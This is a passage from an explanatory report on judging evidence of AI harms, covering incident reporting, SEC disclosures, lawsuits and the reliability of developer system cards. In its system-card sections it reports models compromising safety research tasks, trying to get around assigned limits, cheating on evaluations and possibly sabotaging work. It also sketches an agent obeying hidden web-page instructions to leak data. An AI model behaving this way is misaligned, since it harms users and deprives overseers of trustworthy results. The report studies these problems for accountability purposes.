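Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. CSET said crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot rose significantly from 2019 to 2023, to more than 736. But companies did not have to report them under NHTSA's order for roughly the first half of that period, so some of the increase must be crashes that would have gone uncounted in 2019.

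A second break came in June 2025, when NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies no longer had to report minor automated-vehicle crashes if they expected the property damage to be $1,000 or less, or driver-assistance crashes whose only consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. The change came in the middle of the period in which Mengesha and colleagues found that incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. Most of those incidents involved only property damage.

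A rough calculation shows how much of the fall the new threshold could explain. At the 2024 rate, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 incidents, 740 more than the 1,021 recorded. If half of the 1,760 had happened after the change, the threshold would have had to exclude 84% of that half to explain the whole fall. If two-thirds had happened after it, because the fleets were growing, the threshold would have had to exclude 63% of those. A $1,000 threshold probably doesn't exclude that many collisions, since even light damage to a modern car is expensive to repair. So the rate very likely fell, but by less than the difference between the raw figures. Applying the stricter definition to both years would correct for the change.

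### What companies tell investors

American law also requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to describe their "material" risks in public filings before anything goes wrong. They can face legal liability for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities.

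Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to find out whether companies warn of the kinds of harm that their AI systems cause. They collected 18,229 filings made from January 2015 to September 2026 by 328 companies. Each company had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one of the 9,001 incidents in their merged set. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then looked for each incident's risk type in the filings in force when the incident began and in the next periodic filing. They could do this for only 1,901 incidents, mostly because the others involved no company that files with the SEC.

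| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not disclosed it before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

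Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of "system failures", in which a system makes errors, breaks down or is attacked. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information and concentration of power. Discrimination and privacy were in between, with the risk type disclosed for fewer than half of the incidents.

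A company can pass this test just by mentioning the right type of risk, and nearly half of the valid matches that were checked rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. In 88% of the cases where a company had already disclosed the risk type, it left the passage unchanged or reworded it without adding anything relevant. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had materialised.

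The 50% figure partly depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share that companies never disclosed falls to 42%. If a mention of any AI harm counts as a match, it falls to 26%, which means that in about a quarter of incidents the company's filings named no AI harm at all.

### Why investors hear about crashes and not disinformation

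Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern by who can make the company pay. A fatal crash can lead to a recall, lawsuits and lost sales, which investors care about. People who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain or sue, so some of those harms also become financial risks. Disinformation affects the public at large but seldom gives any one person a claim against the company. The wording of the filings supports this account. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the AI safety and system failures category, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim, through costs such as fines or damage to its reputation.

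Fraud is a useful test of the explanation because scams on a company's service might be expected to worry investors. In 42% of fraud incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Most of these incidents involved someone outside the company misusing its system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the victims bear most of the cost.

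To check whether chance could produce the gap between system failures and social system harms, the researchers shuffled the risk types a thousand times among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

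But the study measures only disclosures, so readers can't tell from it whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or should have been disclosed. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, perhaps because no single AI failure matters much to companies that large.

Disclosure has become much more common. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although for social system harms it has stayed above 95%. Much of the overall improvement may come from standard wording. An earlier study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies began to list cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed to them, and the warnings became worse at predicting breaches. If every company warns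 of every AI risk, the filings will cover nearly all incidents, but investors will learn very little from them.

The filings also omit several of the most important developers. The study excluded OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic and X because they were privately owned, even though OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents that remain. Malicious use makes up 43% of the full set but only 8% of the matched incidents, since many scam reports don't name the company whose system the criminals used. Analysts can use the filings to see what large listed companies think might cost them money, but the filings are a poor guide to how AI affects everyone else.

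### Court records

A lawsuit can produce more detail about one failure than any other public source, including complete chat logs and internal emails. But lawyers write most of the documents in order to win. How much weight a document deserves depends on the stage of the case it comes from:

- **Complaint.** The plaintiff's lawyers set out their version of events. They may quote real conversations at length, but they choose which ones.
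- **Ruling on a motion to dismiss.** The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. If the case goes ahead, the court has not confirmed any of the facts.
- **Discovery.** Each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This can bring out evidence that a company never meant to publish, though courts often keep much of it confidential, and the public may see only the passages that one side chose to quote.
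- **Verdict.** A judge or jury decides which facts are more likely than not to be true. Few cases get this far.
- **Settlement.** The parties end the case, usually without an admission of fault and often on secret terms.

A lawsuit can end before a court decides whether an AI system caused harm, as the best-known chatbot case did. A mother sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, who had not yet weighed any evidence, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Many people nevertheless took the ruling as a sign that the company was at fault. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. The complaint is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, if the logs it quotes are complete, but it gives only the mother's side on what caused the death.

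The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. A verdict like that encourages more people to sue, so filings could rise sharply the following year even if the products had become safer. A ruling for the companies could likewise reduce filings without any improvement in safety.

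### Does liability stop companies from recording harm?

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped in 2018 that companies and governments would eventually share incident data with it. He now thinks the effort has probably reached an impasse, and blames the law more than a lack of interest. A plaintiff must show harm to win damages, and an incident record is a written account of harm. If a company writes down honestly what went wrong and why, the other side's lawyers may obtain the document through discovery, so the organisations that understand AI failures best have a strong reason not to document them.

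Companies do keep related records, such as user complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These serve some of the same purposes as incident records without describing anything as a harm. A company with thousands of complaints on file may therefore truthfully tell an outsider that it has recorded no incidents.

McGregor bases the claim on years of consulting with researchers and governments, not on a measurement of how much companies leave unrecorded. Evidence from other fields makes the claim plausible. Wei and Heim cite several studies in which fear of identification and reprisal was a main reason why individuals did not report safety problems. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to disclose six cases of misbehaviour does little to contradict the claim, because none of the cases had significant consequences and so there was little to sue over.

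Liability can also reduce harm, which a count of missing records would not show. When US states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. One possible reason is that companies became more careful. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. For AI, nobody has measured whether the threat of a lawsuit does more to hide evidence of harm or to reduce the harm itself.

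McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a form that doesn't add to the companies' liability. Products might become safer, but people who rely on public sources would learn no more than before, and possibly less, because the lawyers would influence what the companies wrote down.

For governments, he recommends starting with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Officials already have established ways to share data on software vulnerabilities, and companies object less because sharing this data doesn't make them look as if they injured anyone. He sees promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, which would define terms such as "hazard" and "misuse" and create a path towards federal incident reporting. A public record built this way would cover cyberattacks long before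 it covered cases involving chatbots and self-harm.

### Confidential and hybrid reporting

The usual model for a confidential reporting system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes identifying details. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown.

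The railways copied the model with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part in a similar system, also run by NASA, and some later withdrew. An AI version could easily attract few participants too. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. AI also causes harm in many different sectors, so there is no single professional community like pilots to recruit.

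Wei and Heim trace many of the difficulties to a conflict between learning, which requires that people can admit mistakes without fear, and accountability, which requires identifying whoever was responsible. Few systems manage both, but the EU is trying to. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73, under which reports go to the authorities that can order a product off the market.

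CSET proposes a hybrid system with three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain serious incidents, individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public would have a separate, accessible channel. An independent board would investigate the most significant cases, much as accident investigators do in transport. CSET argues that no single channel is adequate alone. In American healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

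Several reporting channels together can capture most incidents, as bird strikes show. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States were reported to the regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. With an estimate of the share reported, analysts can correct the count for missing events and compare one year with another. No comparable estimate exists for AI incidents in general.

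Any channel for the public would have to be close to where people already complain. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For AI, most complaints will probably go to the company that runs the app. The developer of the underlying model and the authorities won't hear about them unless that company passes them on.

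A confidential reporting system would still give outside analysts some information, though less than a public one. Analysts can use NASA's published findings to establish that a hazard exists and how it arises, but not to determine which company is most dangerous. The number of reports depends on how willing people are to come forward as well as how often things go wrong.

### What standards contribute

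Reports from different channels are useful together only if they count the same things. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 that lists 29 kinds of information about an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. McGregor writes that the framework led the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to begin work on their own incident standards. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents also aims to align with international efforts such as the OECD's incident monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

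The number of incidents that a reporting rule captures depends heavily on how it defines an incident. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1% of the safety incidents that staff reported had caused major harm, about 18% had caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% had caused none. Out of 1,000 such reports, a rule that covered only major harm would capture fewer than 10, one that covered any harm would capture somewhat under 200, and one that also covered near misses would capture them all. Two countries with equally safe hospitals could therefore publish totals that differed a hundredfold because they used different definitions.

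Standards can also improve what each report contains. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public accounts of incidents involving AI agents usually lack the information needed to find the cause. They want investigators to have logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Suppose an agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger. The logs might show that the agent followed hidden instructions on a web page, and the documentation might show that the developer had no filter for such instructions. A news story would probably report only that the data leaked. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep this material for investigators even when it is too sensitive to publish.

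The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It turns Article 55's vague deadline for reporting serious incidents into specific ones, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It also sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches, so figures based on the Code could include a theft that harmed nobody, while figures based on the Act's definition leave it out.

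None of these documents is evidence about the size of a risk. Committees write standards for problems that their members consider important or likely to attract regulation, and a rare harm may get a standard before a common one. A company's signature on the Code also doesn't show that it has a risk under control. If a signatory reports no serious incidents for a year, it may have had none, or it may have failed to detect them. An authority would need to inspect the company's logs and complaints to tell which.

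## How far can a developer's system card be trusted?

Much of what the public learns about a new model's dangerous abilities comes from a system card written by the company that sells the model. Incident-reporting laws are no substitute, because a bad test result that harms nobody doesn't count as an incident.

A system card contains measurements, the developer's opinion of what they mean, promises, and sometimes short accounts of tests by outsiders. Analysts need to judge each of these separately because an outsider can check only some of them.

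### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) includes all four kinds of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested | Partly. Outsiders can test the released model, but only with the safeguards on |
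| Result from internal records | Anthropic's measures show no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI | Almost nothing, since only Anthropic has the records |
| Interpretation | The model does not have "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to making novel chemical or biological weapons | Whether the conclusion follows from the published results |
| Promise | Anthropic is working to reduce the number of harmless requests that its cybersecurity filters block | Users may notice an improvement, but Anthropic sets no deadline in the summary |
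| Outside finding | External testing of the model's AI research abilities was "consistent" with Anthropic's own view | The tester's own account, if there is one |

The measurements are the most solid part of a system card, but they can be less informative than they look. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in one evaluation Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1. An 85% fall could be from 200 attempts per thousand tasks to 30, or from 2 to 0.3. Thirty attempts per thousand would still worry a company that runs thousands of tasks a day, so anyone who quotes the percentage should also quote the underlying rates.

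Claims can also get stronger as they move from the card to announcements and news coverage. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. Anthropic wrote in the card that Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it chose to report. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), described the model as "more resistant than Opus 5", and Help Net Security wrote of stronger defences. All three descriptions can be true, but only the card's wording allows for the possibility that some tests showed no improvement.

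Interpretations are harder to check, partly because one can rest on another. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known weapons, but argues that it does not reach CB-2, a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models. Anthropic's reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. To check that judgment, a reader has to go back to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published three weeks earlier.

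The conclusion also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. Anthropic says the weaknesses limit the model's ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected to that test when it appeared in an earlier card. He says the threshold previously covered any significant help to people trying to make such weapons. A model that saved a skilled team a year of work without replacing any of its experts might cross the old threshold but not the new one. Mowshowitz adds that the policy calls the change a revision, while the card calls it a clarification. His post is scathing, but readers can check that point by comparing the two documents.

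Other conclusions in the card are based on searches that found nothing. Anthropic sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). How reassuring this is depends on who searched, for how long and with what tools. A hundred experts failing to break a safeguard in a month is much better evidence than two failing in an afternoon.

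Readers can also easily misunderstand what outside testers have confirmed. The launch announcement names METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Frontier Design as external evaluators. In the next sentence, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is the strongest performer so far on the company's own automated behavioural audit. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes this audit as covering roughly 2,000 scenarios. METR (2026) looked mainly at whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and its summary does not assess the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. METR also did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

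### What three reports left out

A card is easier to judge against a list of what it ought to contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed such a list after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon. The checklist has six parts:

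- **Threat:** what danger the test relates to, which scores would be worrying, and an example question
- **Construction:** how many questions there are and how the answers are graded
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and what prompts and tools the model had
- **Performance:** average or best scores, with the number of runs and the uncertainty
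- **Baseline:** how well human experts do on the same test
- **Interpretation:** what the company concludes, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

STREAM rates only the reporting. A company could get full marks for describing a poor test very clearly.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently rated most of the tests, and all three authors then settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

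The checklist has 28 entries, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. That leaves 23 criteria. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of them, and only eight were fully met for any test. None of the three reports met the other seven, which included:

- an example question from a test
- full details of how the testers elicited the model's answers
- a concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion

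The reports documented individual tests less fully than the pooled figures suggest. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions.

Details missing from a system card can change what a score means. The Claude report, for example, included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Because it showed none of the questions, readers could not tell whether they asked for textbook facts or for a workable plan. A high score would be far more alarming if they asked for a plan.

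Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model did, which made the model look better.

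A sample of three can't represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot. Other developers had released too little to compare, or no report at all, so typical practice in 2025 was probably worse. The companies also wrote these reports before the checklist existed. Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, acknowledge that reasonable people could rate some items differently. They also have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The study is therefore a useful guide to where gaps tend to be, but a reader would have to apply the checklist again to judge a card from September 2026.

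### How an answer format can hide progress

One test in the o3 report shows how much a small methodological choice can matter. In the Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models must find what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version where the model picks a single correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder version where the model must identify every correct answer, and later used it to test both of the models below.

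| Answer format | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer, as OpenAI reported | 59% | 59% | None |
| Identify all the correct answers, as SecureBio recommends | 35% | 44% | 9 percentage points |

OpenAI's report suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems, but on SecureBio's version, o3's score was about a quarter higher than o1's. An official deciding whether each new model needed stricter biological safeguards could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two results.

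The easier format rewards partial knowledge, because a model that can rule out the obviously wrong answers has a good chance of choosing the right one. To identify the full set of right answers, it has to judge every answer correctly. If o1 already got nearly all the questions answerable with partial knowledge, o3's better understanding would add little to its score in the easier format.

Reed and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't establish it. A score of 59% is well short of 100%, so the easier test had not obviously reached its limit. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, which could explain some of the gap between the two rows.

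The case doesn't show that OpenAI chose the format to hide a gain. OpenAI named the format in its report, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. OpenAI also clearly explained a change in the opposite direction on another test, from multiple-choice questions to harder, open-ended ones. But it didn't warn in the o3 report that the virology format might be too easy to separate the two models. Analysts should therefore be wary of a statement that a new model is "no better" than the last one unless there is evidence that the test can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

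### How many claims can outsiders verify?

Two other studies checked whether published material supported individual claims. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on six points related to reproducibility, using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

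Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims on a three-point scale based on OECD principles:

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The 21% and 38.1% figures measure different things, since a claim can have good support without giving an outsider enough information to repeat the test. The samples also differ. Mahule's came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Many cards on Hugging Face describe small models from small teams, and HELM's reports come from outside evaluators, so Mahule's result may not apply to the long system cards of the largest companies.

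Neither study gives a precise estimate. Chaudhury calls his audit a proof of concept, and if its 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could easily lie anywhere between 13% and 33%. Mahule gives a narrower range for the overall figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, but it accounts only for sampling error. Each paper lists a single author, and a stricter or more lenient reader could get quite different numbers from the same rubric. Mahule rated all the claims on one scale, so the finding that safety claims had weaker support than claims in general is more useful than either percentage.

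Outsiders can't check some claims even when the wording is clear. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the material needed to check different types of claim. For example, to test a claim that compares a finished model with its base model, an outsider needs the base model, the training settings, the software that ran the evaluation and the reward model (the system that scored the model's answers during training). Developers almost never release the last two.

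Statements about training data are particularly hard to check. In the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company said it had trained the model only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. It had in fact trained on a reshuffled mixture that also included the public test questions, as it acknowledged in a later correction. The error didn't invalidate the scores it now reports, which come from a separate, semi-private set that it did not use in training. But an outsider reading the original card would have had little chance of spotting the mistake. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but readers of any card rely on the developer to find such errors.

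The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The indicators changed between the two editions, so the fall could reflect more demanding indicators as well as less openness. To measure the trend, an analyst would have to compare only the indicators that appeared in both years. The 2025 score does show that developers, on average, disclosed less than half of the information the index covers.

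### Regressions beneath reassuring headlines

In 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. By the time *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* appeared, a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both models for every user, so for a while the public couldn't test them and had to rely on documents.

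Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or unpublished methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that paying customers can't use.

Simula's researchers identified several ways in which the models had become less safe than earlier ones. Their most serious charge is that Anthropic disclosed these "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that the model handled conversations about self-harm less well.

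The executive summary largely supports the criticism about self-harm. Anthropic began the relevant paragraph by saying that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on tests that included users' wellbeing. It then reported that they rarely refuse harmless requests, and only in the third sentence mentioned "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic did disclose the problem in a prominent part of the card, but someone who read only the paragraph's opening would have got the wrong impression.

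Anthropic added that it had largely fixed the problem on claude.ai by changing the system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation in its own app. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so the fix may not have protected their users. This limit matters more to an analyst following the chatbot cases discussed earlier than the general statement that performance was similar.

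Simula's summary gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates. But the direction of the change is fairly credible, because the result came from a government institute and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

Simula also criticised Anthropic for a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Such a measure could prevent misuse, but it also interferes with independent testing, because an outsider who got a low score couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had suppressed it.

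Many of the problems weren't specific to Anthropic. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and similar limits on reproducibility in the OpenAI and Google cards. It judged that Anthropic provided more information than either company on comparisons with competitors and on contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination. An analyst who marked Anthropic down for every fault that its longer card revealed would reward companies that disclosed less.

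Critics and companies may also be discussing different versions of a card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first appeared on 9 June, and its changelog lists corrections made two days later. Figures in three sections had the name Mythos instead of Fable, and the earlier text had described an initial version of the safeguards on frontier language-model development. Anyone who quotes a card should record the date of the version they used, as they would for a copy of an incident database.

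### Why developers leave details out

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. An example question about a pathogen, or the prompts that drew a model's most dangerous answers, could help an attacker. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well by using memorized answers. Elicitation methods can have commercial value too.

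Reed and colleagues accept these concerns but think companies could still publish more. A company could remove the name of the pathogen from an example question and leave the rest, as OpenAI has done. Publishing one question also carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test. When even a redacted version would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card. STREAM gives credit for such statements, so a company can withhold hazardous details without losing marks.

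Lack of time is a weaker excuse. McCaslin and colleagues describe staff and outside testers working under intense pressure to meet commercial release dates, which makes mistakes more likely. That pressure would explain errors like those in the changelogs, but the company sets the release date. Many of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found would also have taken little time to fill. For example, a developer could have copied the number of questions or the human experts' scores from a benchmark's original paper.

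None of the security reasons explains why a company wouldn't say which results would have changed its conclusion. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test, but neither explained how a different combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Companies may want to keep some discretion, since the science is young and no single test settles the matter. But if they don't state in advance which results would count as bad, almost any set of scores can seem to support release.

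### Why admissions deserve more weight than reassurance

Companies in other industries have published misleading evidence that their products were safe. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They don't accuse AI developers of doing the same, but these cases show how far interest bias can distort a seller's claims.

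A company has much less reason to invent a fault, as with OpenAI's 0.15% figure for users who show signs of suicidal planning. The difference this makes can be large. Suppose there's a 50% chance that a new model has become less safe in some respect, and that its developer behaves as follows:

| | Developer reports no problem | Developer admits a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Model has become less safe | 60% of the time | 40% of the time |
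| Model has not become less safe | 98% of the time | 2% of the time |

If the developer reports no problem, the chance that the model has become less safe falls from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or about 38%. If the developer admits a decline, the chance rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. The percentages in the table are made up, but whenever a company hides some bad results and rarely invents them, its reassurances are still evidence, though much weaker evidence than its admissions.

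In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic admits that the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations, and that it gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests. Anthropic also reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, which is obviously damaging for a company that promotes its safety record. Anthropic ran that test without its production safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what customers will experience. It does show how much protection depends on those safeguards, a fact that a company could have hidden by testing only the protected version.

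Some apparent admissions also serve the company's interests. When a company says a model is powerful enough to require special biological safeguards, customers and investors also hear that the model is very capable. Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities therefore deserves less extra weight than its report of a low refusal rate. A company can also admit small faults to make a larger reassurance more believable. The extra weight should therefore apply only to the particular fault admitted, and its reported size is usually best treated as a minimum.

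A general statement about the limits of testing isn't an admission in this sense. For example, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations can't identify every possible failure before release. That is true of every developer, and saying so doesn't hurt Anthropic.

### What outside auditors could add

Outsiders already test many important models, but under conditions that limit what they can establish. For Opus 5.5, METR had 10 business days of access through Anthropic's API, used five tasks, and received no payment. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

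OpenAI had more control over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The report still included an unfavourable finding, that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating on its tests than for any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. But readers can't know whether OpenAI had other findings removed.

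METR came closer to an audit when it reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, which considers whether the model might deliberately undermine people's work. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy, so it could compare the company's reasoning with evidence that the public didn't have. It reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision. METR also promised to publish an updated review if changes in Anthropic's final public version materially affected its opinions. This makes it harder for a company to get approval for one text and publish another.

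*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would make differences like these visible to readers. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit can support. The lowest is a time-limited assessment with restricted access, much like the outside testing that companies already arrange. The highest is "treaty-grade" verification, whose conclusions should hold even if the company takes every opportunity to cut corners and deceive the auditor. A card could then state the level of its audit instead of just naming an outside organisation.

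An auditor with enough access could check many of the claims that Chaudhury's and Simula's outsiders could not. For example, it could examine the internal records behind Anthropic's statement about its pace of development, or confirm which puzzles went into a model's training data. It could also find out whether the company had run tests and left them out of the card, which even a detailed account of the published tests would not reveal. Deeper audits would require companies to share more secrets, and the extra time they take would be hard to fit into the current pace of releases.

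Audit findings also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving each conclusion a validity period, after which readers should not rely on it without another review. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and described its wider margin against jailbreaks as temporary. An auditor's approval of the safeguards in September might not apply to the system in use by December.

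A public register could help readers keep track of these changes. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise when they are being tested, suggests giving each claim in a system card its own identifier and linking it to the test, the scoring method and the available evidence. Auditors could then narrow or withdraw one claim without rewriting the whole card. Because companies might weaken their claims until they are easy to defend, the paper would also have them report the difference between the original claim and the narrower one. Readers would still have to notice how much weaker the new claim was.

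## What do red-team exercises and safety tests show?

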